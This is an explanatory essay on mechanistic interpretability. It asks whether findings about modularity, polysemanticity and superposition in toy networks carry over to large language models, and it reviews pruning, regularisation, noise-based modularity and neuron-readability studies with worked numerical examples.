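# Do interpretability methods that work on modular toy networks also work on large language models?

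## What are modularity, polysemanticity and superposition, and what would count as transfer?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by finding out what its parts do. Much of their strongest evidence comes from *toy networks*, small networks that they train or build by hand to do an artificial task whose correct internal steps they know or can work out. People most want to explain *production models*, the large models that companies train on natural data such as web text and deploy to users. Many companies keep the weights of these models secret, so most published tests instead use smaller "open-weight" models, which anyone can download.

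A trained toy network often divides into parts that match the parts of its task, so a researcher can remove one piece and see one ability disappear. Large language models, by contrast, are usually described as *entangled*, meaning that their functions share parts and a change to one disturbs others. Before asking whether methods transfer from toy networks to language models, we need to define both this contrast and what counts as transfer.

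### Neurons, directions and circuits

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds a constant called a *bias*, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of layers of such neurons. For a given input, the outputs of a layer's neurons (its *activations*) form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron.

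Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, from its first layer to its last. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers process each token on its own. Both add their results to the stream, so the stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs.

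A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a line in an image curving to the left. This definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. They were more confident that features usually correspond to directions in activation space. In the standard example, subtracting a language model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gives a result close to its vector for "queen".

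No axis in the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This singles out the neurons' own axes and makes training more likely to line features up with them, but doesn't guarantee it.

Researchers use *ablation* to learn what a component does. They set the activity of a neuron, an attention head or a direction to zero, or replace it with activity from elsewhere, and measure which behaviour gets worse. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections thought to carry out one behaviour, and its *faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the induction circuit as a model case.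 This circuit combines a head that attends to the previous token with an "induction head". Together they detect that the current token has occurred before and predict the token that followed it last time. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the circuit makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction.

### Three properties that come apart

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. Researchers observe polysemanticity by checking which inputs activate a neuron. They disagree about how much of it large language models contain.

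*Superposition* is one proposed explanation of that observation. A network has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. The definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that every feature's direction overlap with at least one other feature's, and that a single decoder still be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated error.

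Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back puts each feature on its own neuron again with no information lost. Polysemanticity also doesn't require a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and the training penalty then kept them there.

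Sometimes the mixing is the right way to do the computation. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers *x* and *y* by approximating the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and taking the difference, since (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*. A researcher who varies *x* and *y* one at a time will find neurons that seem to respond to both, though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The essay still says that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice, and it gives no demonstration of the alternative in a real model. The distinction matters because a suitable rotation undoes the 45-degree case, but no rotation can give each feature its own axis when superposition packs in more features than there are axes.

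*Modularity* is the separation of a network's functions into *modules*. A module is a set of neurons, a set of weights or a subspace of the activations that performs one function and can be removed without impairing the others. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test for modules using double dissociation, a method from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They point out that polysemantic neurons and superposition don't determine the result. A dense rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer and still leave each in its own subspace. A network whose neurons are all monosemantic can also fail the test if both functions depend on the same neurons.

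Four small cases, each with two coordinates and two tasks, show the properties varying separately.

| Arrangement | Does one coordinate carry unrelated features? | Superposition? | Modular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one per coordinate, one for each task | No | No | Yes |
| The same, rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | No | Yes, but only along the rotated directions |
| Four features as two opposite pairs, one pair per coordinate, each task using one pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
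| Two features, one per coordinate, both tasks using both | No | No | No |

In the row with the opposite pairs, two features share each coordinate, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative, so the network has twice as many features as dimensions. But the pairs are at right angles to each other, and deleting one coordinate destroys one task and leaves the other intact. A network can therefore have superposition inside a module and still have clean boundaries between modules. Sharing across functions makes a network hard to take apart, and neither a count of features nor a list of polysemantic neurons measures that sharing.

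### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted an unambiguous demonstration that networks use superposition at all, and knew of none before theirs. Their input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each standing for one feature. Every feature is zero with probability *S* (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

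output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Training minimises the squared error between the output and the original input, weighting important features more heavily. The columns of *W* are the feature directions. Each off-diagonal entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is the dot product of two feature directions, and measures how much one feature, when active, leaks into the reading of another. Elhage and colleagues call this *interference*.

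Without the ReLU, the trained network keeps the *m* most important features, gives each its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest. With the ReLU, what it stores depends on sparsity. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when all features were always active. It stored four at 80% sparsity, in two pairs of opposite directions, and all five at 90%, in a pentagon.

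The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Five arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, its output before the bias and ReLU is 1. Its two neighbours each have an output of cos 72° = 0.31, although neither is present. The two features on the far side have an output of cos 144° = −0.81, which the ReLU changes to zero, the correct value. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every output brings the neighbours to zero too, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69.

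With two features active, everything depends on which two.

| Active at strength 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 (on either side of 2) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neighbouring features that are active together reinforce each other, and their outputs happen to be exactly right. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, each leaks 0.31 into feature 2. The bias removes only one of the two leaks, so the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2 even though it is absent. Features 1 and 3 also suppress each other, so their own outputs are zero. A better decoder would not help, because their two arrows add up to the same arrow that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62.

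Trained networks reduce the loss of signal by making the arrows longer. With arrows of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 for a single feature at full strength and still zero for its neighbours. However, fainter signals come out too small, and features 1 and 3 still collide.

Training can settle on such a code when features are sparse, because damaging pairs are then rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon from five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs. If the features are independent, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, and about half of those involve a damaging pair. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active together on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be useless.

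Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case that gives the general rule. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each active with probability *p*, must share a single dimension. Storing one and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of *p*. Storing them in opposite directions and applying a ReLU gets both wrong, but only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*², so the expected squared error is 2*p*². The ratio of the second error to the first is 2*p*, so storing both features is better whenever *p* is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as *p* shrinks. This requires the ReLU, because the best purely linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

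Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, so a wide layer can represent a great many features that each interfere only slightly with the others. Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Their networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features when the features were sparse enough.

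None of this proves that language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would. They were right to be cautious, because Shi and colleagues note that even among toy networks, the shapes change with the training objective and the correlations between features.

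### Three senses of transfer

"It works on large models too" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The *finding* transfers if a mechanism discovered in a small network also exists in a large one. Trott lists five possible criteria for calling two mechanisms the same: they perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Two mechanisms can meet some of these criteria and not others. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token in small language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in models of every size, but their position among the layers varied a good deal. A report that two models have "the same heads"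 therefore gives the reader little information without the criterion used.

The *procedure* transfers if a method still yields usable output on the larger model. This test can be very easy to pass. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It will return a dictionary for almost any activations, including ones that break its assumptions, such as when a feature follows a curve instead of a straight line. A fairer test is whether the output lets someone predict, detect or change the model's behaviour better than a simpler method would.

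The *validation* transfers if a method's success on networks with known answers is a reason to trust its answers where nobody can check them. This is the most demanding sense of transfer, and papers that open with a toy demonstration often rely on it implicitly. Shi and colleagues point out that a good score on synthetic data establishes that the method recovers features from that particular data generator, and that extending the conclusion to a trained network requires checking how the network's features are distributed and represented. That check requires the same information the method was supposed to provide.

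A method can transfer in one sense but not in another. Researchers might find a toy network's algorithm in a language model by hand after every automatic method has missed it. An SAE might reliably flag dangerous requests even though its dictionary doesn't match the features the model uses.

### Why the missing answer key matters

A useful procedure is enough for some purposes, but auditing a model for safety requires more. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers rule out whole classes of harmful circuit and expose problems that nobody had thought to look for. An incomplete list cannot show that a harmful circuit is absent, and they also doubted that methods limited to a narrow range of inputs would be enough.

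Checking completeness requires *ground truth*, the known correct answer about a network's internals, which exists almost only for networks that someone built or constrained so that the answer would be known. Elhage and colleagues could study superposition in their toy networks because they had chosen the features. Networks trained on board games are a partial exception because the rules fix the state of the board at every move. Researchers can test whether a method recovers that state, but the network may also use features they don't know about.

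The models in between are also a limited sample. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that most direct work on finding circuits uses models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the field's research uses just three model families, which leaves it somewhat unclear how far the results generalise. An argument from a toy network to the audit of a production model therefore usually takes two steps, from the toy to an open-weight stand-in and from the stand-in to the deployed model. Experiments can test whether a method remains useful after the first step, but it is harder to tell whether its answers are correct, because the open-weight model, unlike the toy, has no known answers to check them against.

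## When does a small network split a task into modules?

An argument from toy networks to large models works only if the toy networks have modules. When an MLP is trained on a function composed of simpler functions, the function it learns may split into parts that don't interact, and its weights may or may not divide the neurons into matching groups. There is good evidence that the learned function splits this way, at least for simple formulas, but that evidence doesn't show that the weights do too.

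### Separable functions

The evidence about functions comes from *KAN 2.0* (2024). Its main subject is the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in which each connection carries a learned function of one variable where an MLP has a single weight. It also presents a "tree converter" that works on either kind of network and finds the order in which the inputs combine. One test case is

f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

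The converter uses only derivatives. If two inputs belong to separate terms of a sum, changing one doesn't change how sensitive the function is to the other, so their mixed second derivative is zero. Here ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₃ is zero everywhere, while ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is 8x₁x₂. So x₁ and x₂ form one group, and by the same reasoning x₃ and x₄ form another.

The converter then checks whether a group acts through a single intermediate quantity. If it does, the direction of the gradient with respect to the group's inputs doesn't depend on the other inputs. The pair x₁ and x₂ passes this test because its gradient is always parallel to (x₁, x₂), whatever x₃ and x₄ are. Finally, the ratio of the two derivatives is x₁/x₂, a function of x₁ times a function of x₂, so the intermediate quantity can be written as a term in x₁ plus a term in x₂. Repeating the tests gives a tree in which x₁ joins x₂, x₃ joins x₄, and the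 two results join each other. A KAN and an MLP both had this tree by the end of training, though their trees differed earlier on.

*KAN 2.0* treats the network as a black box and doesn't use the network's weights to build the tree. The converter also accepts a formula, which has no weights. Two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, so they get the same tree even if they are wired differently.

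For example, suppose a network's weights split cleanly into one half for x₁ and x₂ and another for x₃ and x₄. If we add two neurons that both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₃) and connect them to the output with weights of +1 and −1, their contributions cancel at every input. The function and the tree stay the same, but the weights now connect the two halves.

As tests of functions, the tests also have weaknesses, since their results can depend on the random seed and on the threshold for calling a derivative zero. Training fits the function's values but doesn't ensure that the second derivatives are right. For example, adding 0.01 sin(x/0.01) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its second derivative by 100. *KAN 2.0* describes such extreme cases as unlikely in practice.

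The same work also tests for anatomical modularity. The test places each layer's neurons in a row and swaps them to shorten the strong connections, which leaves the function unchanged and makes any clusters visible. In an MLP that computed the parity of each of five separate pairs of input bits, swapping revealed the modules. In an MLP that computed a majority vote of three majority votes, the first layer showed some grouping, but the overall structure stayed unclear. The weights of an MLP that has learned a composite function therefore show the composition in some cases but not in others.

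### What ordinary training does to the weights

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested the weights of conventionally trained MLPs. One of their tasks was a Boolean function with four inputs and four outputs. Two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two inputs. For each input-output pair, they multiplied the absolute weights along every path connecting the two and added up the products. If a network had separated the two halves of the task, these totals would be much smaller for pairs that crossed between halves than for pairs within the same half.

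Nine networks, with one, two or three hidden layers and three different widths, were trained to perfect accuracy. Only those with one hidden layer passed the test. Each comparison involved only a few input-output pairs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the totals were equal. But a clean separation should have been easy to see, since the correct total between halves is zero.

A second task had an intermediate result that many outputs could reuse. Layers of three and two neurons were enough to learn the task, but wider networks spread the computation over nearly all their neurons. The number of neurons needed to account for 90% of the path weight grew with the width.

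Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, also found that ordinary training didn't produce modules. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned four unrelated functions, each of its own input, but the four channels stayed mixed. They attribute this to there being vastly more mixed solutions than modular ones, with the training error favouring neither. A modular solution has to keep the channels apart in every layer, whereas a mixed one can combine them in almost any way early on and separate them later.

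### Pruning, short connections and noise

If the error doesn't favor modular networks over non-modular ones, something else has to produce the modules. Patil and colleagues used pruning. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the error, retrained, and repeated until the network could no longer match its original accuracy. They then did the same with individual connections, starting from the smallest weights. In the pruned network, they grouped neurons that fed the same later neurons and merged groups in adjacent layers when most of their connections ran between them.

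They tried each Boolean task on 36 networks. The method usually recovered the intended modules when the network was deeper than the function's own hierarchy, and it failed in informative ways otherwise:

- In networks with too few layers for a five-level function, the modules closest to the inputs survived, but the intermediate and output modules merged into one.
- When two sub-functions shared many inputs, their early neurons tended to merge.
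- When few outputs reused an intermediate result, the networks were less likely to compute it in a module of its own.

On images of two handwritten digits side by side, pruning split the network into two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder task, the network had to compute three logical functions of the two digits. The output modules were easy to find and the input modules appeared in the deeper networks, but at every depth tried, the middle layers usually did not split. The module boundaries were therefore clearest next to the inputs and outputs, which are already divided by the task's design.

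*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalizes long connections. The method gives each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training error for each connection, equal to the connection's length times the absolute value of its weight. It also periodically swaps neurons within a layer if that lowers the penalty. If sideways distance is ignored, the penalty reduces to the standard L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and drives many weights to zero. On the paper's demonstration task, L1 alone gave a network that was "neither modular nor optimally sparse", while the full method produced two parallel modules.

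They also trained a network to compute y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). Anyone doing this by hand would first work out the sum under the root. In the trained network, only one neuron was active in the third hidden layer, and its activity closely tracked that sum. Such a network is close to ideal for interpretability, but it is less accurate. The error on this formula rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

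Visible clusters are also not always functional modules. A network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 under the same penalty split into three distinct trees, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The trees seem to make partial contributions to a single answer, with none performing a function of its own. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters who correct each other's errors, but a network with that much redundancy should stay accurate after losing one tree.

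Qian and colleagues added noise to each neuron's activity during training and varied how the size of the noise depended on the activity. The four channels stayed mixed when the noise had a constant size. They separated in every layer when the variance of the noise grew with the activity (Poisson noise) or with its square (multiplicative noise).

Constant noise fails because it amounts to an L2 penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and a rotation can mix the channels without changing that sum. Two outgoing weights of 1, one for each channel, give a penalty of 2. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees gives four weights of magnitude about 0.71, and the penalty is still 2.

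Multiplicative noise encourages modules only in a nonlinear network. Suppose a linear network must copy the inputs 1 and 10, and each hidden neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 10% of its value. Separate channels give error variances of 0.01 and 1.00. If the network instead stores the sum, 11, and the difference, −9, and then recombines them, each output has an error variance of 0.505. The total is 1.01 either way, so the noise doesn't favor separate channels. Consistent with this, Qian and colleagues found that a linear network stayed mixed. The noise did favor separate channels with ReLU-like neurons, but much less with neurons whose output levels off at high values.

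They derived a penalty without randomness from this analysis, which multiplies each neuron's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights, and it had the same effect. With this penalty, when the correct function required mixing two of the four inputs first, the network mixed those two in its first layer and kept four separate channels from then on. It did the mixing in its last layer when the function required mixing at the end.

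Stronger noise made the network more modular but less accurate. The amount of training data needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. The network can learn that an output doesn't depend on an input only if some training examples are close enough together to show a slope of zero. If that means dividing each input's range into three and having examples in every cell, then four inputs require examples in 81 cells and eight require them in 6,561. A penalty that finds four modules easily could therefore need an impractical amount of data to find forty.

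### Five arithmetic rules in one network

The tasks so far mostly came in separate pieces. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) trained each network on five overlapping calculations. Given two seven-bit binary numbers, *a* and *b*, the network had to compute *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each calculation had its own seven output bits, but all five shared three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained 30 networks from different random starting points under each condition.

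They then estimated how much each rule's output would change if they removed a single weight. In each block of weights, they marked the most important quarter for each rule. Their modularity score, M, describes how far the importance of the marked weights is concentrated on single rules. For one weight, let *p*ᵣ be the share of its importance that goes to rule *r*. Its score is

(Σ*p*ᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

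and M is the average over the block, with important weights counting for more. Some examples show what the values mean.

| How a weight's importance divides among the rules | Score |
|---|---|
| All to one rule | 1 |
| 95% to one rule, 5% to another | 0.88 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.48 |
| Equally between two rules | 0.38 |
| Equally among three | 0.17 |
| Equally among all five | 0 |

Without a penalty on the weights, median M after 5,000 passes through the training data was 0.278 in the weights leading into the first hidden layer, 0.375 in the second block and 0.277 in the third. Weights shared by two or three rules have scores like these. The scores may overstate how modular the network is, because a weight just outside the top quarter for a rule counts as having no importance for that rule.

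An L1 penalty increased specialisation, mostly in the later blocks. At the lowest strength, which the paper labels 1, the second and third blocks reached 0.440 and 0.481. At strength 5, the third block rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes to 0.883 after 5,000, close to the 95-to-5 split in the table. Strength 10 brought no further gain (final score 0.874). The second block levelled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed comparatively mixed. An L2 penalty at strength 5 produced much weaker specialisation than L1.

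M measures how selective individual weights are. To test whether the selected weights worked together, Shi, Ouyang and Qian kept only those marked for one rule and set the rest to zero. The reduced network still did well on that rule and worse on the others. With a penalty of strength 5, it needed far fewer weights and came close to the full network's accuracy on that rule. Without a penalty, it kept about a quarter of all weights, a share set by the marking procedure, and still lost some accuracy.

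The subnetworks also worked in combination. Feeding the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining, as did computing *a*² and *ab* separately and adding them. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both methods equalled or beat the original network on that rule. Recombination worked to some extent even without a penalty, so the mixed networks also contained reusable parts, though these were larger and more diffuse. A small transformer trained with an L1 penalty on the same five rules formed broadly similar subnetworks.

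The separation was far from complete, though. Shi, Ouyang and Qian ran a further experiment at strength 5 that gave one rule extra weight in training. They measured the gap between a subnetwork's accuracy on its own rule and its accuracy on the other four, relative to the full network. The gap was only about 0.16 to 0.19 in the conditions with the clearest specialisation. This understates the loss of function, because accuracy is the share of correct output bits and guessing gets many of them right. Even so, these subnetworks fall well short of the clean double dissociation that Saha and colleagues look for.

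The task also helps create the pattern. Every weight in the output layer contributes to one bit of one rule, so it is specialised by design. If the penalty removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights except those for one rule, every weight leading into that neuron becomes specialised too. Specialisation can therefore spread backwards from the outputs, which fits the high scores in the last hidden block and the low ones in the first. Shi, Ouyang and Qian acknowledge that they set the rule boundaries and separate outputs themselves, and that it is open whether comparable parts would appear when tasks are implicit.

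These results seem to contradict the finding that L1 alone does not give modules. Liu and colleagues based that finding on how the wiring looked, and Qian and colleagues based it on a search for groups of neurons with shared inputs in a shallow linear network. M is a weaker criterion, because it can be high even when the specialised weights form no visible clusters. Weight-mask studies also rely on a weight-level measure of this kind when neurons are shared. So an L1 penalty reliably makes weights more selective in these networks, but whether it makes the network modular depends on the definition of modularity.

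These experiments give little support to the idea that MLPs modularise spontaneously. The networks found the module boundaries themselves during training, but only because of a penalty, a pruning procedure or a particular kind of noise. In matched comparisons without that intervention, the weights stayed largely mixed. "Ordinary training" is also ambiguous, because it can include dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons. Dropout acts like multiplicative noise, and Qian and colleagues found that it also promotes modular wiring. A claim that a toy network became modular by itself should therefore come with the full training recipe, and the same applies to language models trained to be sparse.

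### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. In a fractured representation, several disconnected mechanisms do a job that one could do. This adds to the problem that entanglement poses for interpretability, because a researcher who finds one mechanism for addition may wrongly conclude that it handles all the addition.

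The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network drew each image by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors picked the images they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the corresponding networks, sometimes adding neurons and connections. There was no target image. One line of descent ended in a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a layered MLP that performed exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the image. The two networks produce skulls that look the same. Since the input is a position in the picture, the response of every hidden neuron in both networks can also be drawn as a picture.

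In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Particular neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Changing one weight may open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole skull.

Looking at single neurons would miss the same tidy features if the trained network held them in rotated directions, as in the 45-degree example. Kumar and colleagues also looked along the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still gave disordered results, while the evolved one still gave meaningful variations. The researchers saw the same disorder in trained ReLU networks.

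The comparison shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internals, and that gradient descent missed a tidy solution. It doesn't show why, because the evolved network's history could matter in several ways. The network grew from a simpler one, acquired symmetry before it depicted a face, and had ancestors chosen by people. Those people could only keep breeding images whose variants were interesting, which favours networks whose images change sensibly when someone alters a weight. The weight test measures that same property. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be responsible, since Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which it produced more bloated networks when given a fixed target image.

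The evidence that this applies to language models is much weaker. Training a network on a single skull doesn't push it to represent symmetry as a general rule, whereas a language model is trained on the same regularities in many different contexts. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a fractured representation, and they suggest testing this by training on many skulls.

The evidence cited for language models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence.

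Such failures fit the hypothesis, but they are poor tests of it. In the word task, a model might change the wrong word to keep the sentence grammatical, even if it had a single mechanism for counting positions. Success is no more informative, because the skull example shows that a network can produce the right output everywhere and still be fractured. Behaviour therefore can't settle the matter, and someone has to look inside the models. Kumar and colleagues cite more direct support from internal studies, which found collections of narrow heuristics for arithmetic and the board game Othello.

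A follow-up paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), weakens the suggestion that open-ended search must replace gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues train a second network alongside the main one to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network's penalty is lower when the reconstruction succeeds. To keep the second network from simply learning to reconstruct disordered activations, they update it only on the activations it already reconstructs best.

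On a Picbreeder butterfly, this made the neurons of gradient-trained networks visibly more regular and symmetrical. The results varied with the random seed, and the highlighted networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse. One version also had many near-duplicate neurons, so regular activations don't seem to guarantee that a network does each job only once.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. Networks on such tasks often memorise their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones, which is known as *grokking*. The standard remedy is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. With it, the median network took 98,000 steps to grok, and adding the new penalty to the attention weights cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the penalty cut the time from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though only six of the eight networks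 grokked within the allotted time. A variant that acted on MLP neurons succeeded in only one of eight.

Pressure towards regular activations can speed up generalisation on a task with a compact exact solution. Testing whether it also makes functions separable would require ablations. The version with the largest speed-ups needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which is feasible for the 9,312 division problems but not for text. A second version avoids this limit and still reached the transition in 13,000 steps with weight decay, so it is the more likely candidate for a trial on language models.

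## Are the neurons of large language models really entangled?

Language models got their reputation for being entangled largely from attempts to read their neurons one at a time, which mostly failed in 2023. In late 2026, several researchers reported that neurons in current models are readable, but others disputed how much that shows. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measured. Describing a neuron also doesn't establish whether several of the model's functions depend on it.

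### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests. The model had a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. A rater scored their interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

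OpenAI ran a larger audit the same year, in a project that Cammarata started there. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activity on other text from the explanation alone. An explanation scored well if the predictions tracked the real activity. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

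Bricken and colleagues suspected superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders to undo it. They had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with a small example. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token.

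- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly. It has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 = 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2 = 0.69.

Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes A with B, even though nothing here is in superposition. So the 2023 audits were good evidence that people couldn't describe neurons, but weaker evidence about why.

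### Crowding in the residual stream

In 2025 Liu, Liu and Gore argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain why larger language models perform better. They started from the toy model of superposition and used weight decay to control how strongly features overlapped. A network in weak superposition represents only the most frequent features, while one in strong superposition represents all of them, with interference between them.

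Two random directions in a space of *m* dimensions have an expected squared dot product of 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves this measure of interference. When superposition was strong, the toy network's loss fell in the same proportion. Liu, Liu and Gore then examined open-weight language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The vectors these models use to predict tokens overlapped as the theory predicts for strong superposition, and the models' loss also fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*.

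Some overlap among these vectors is unavoidable. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. But overlap in the residual stream doesn't show what individual MLP neurons do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none among the neurons.

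One of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more, since 12 layers of 3,072 neurons all write to those 768 dimensions in the same GPT-2 model. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Finally, when a model's weights were split into pieces, its MLPs had fewer active pieces than neurons. Linsefors presents this view as a current belief, but it at least shows that strong superposition of tokens and readable neurons could coexist in one model.

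### The vision evidence, reread

The 2026 challenge began in October with Cammarata's essay, which starts by revisiting InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in that network where a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, meaning that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

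This is a strong objection to that example. In the toy model, packing features together helps only because the output layer can separate them again. If nothing recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, the network gains nothing by storing it there. But one misread circuit doesn't show that no network packs features together.

The retraining experiment gives broader evidence. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The fixed list of output classes next to this layer can't alone explain the improvement, because the original network had the same kind of output. The classes could still push neurons to specialise, much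 as separate output bits did in the network with five arithmetic rules.

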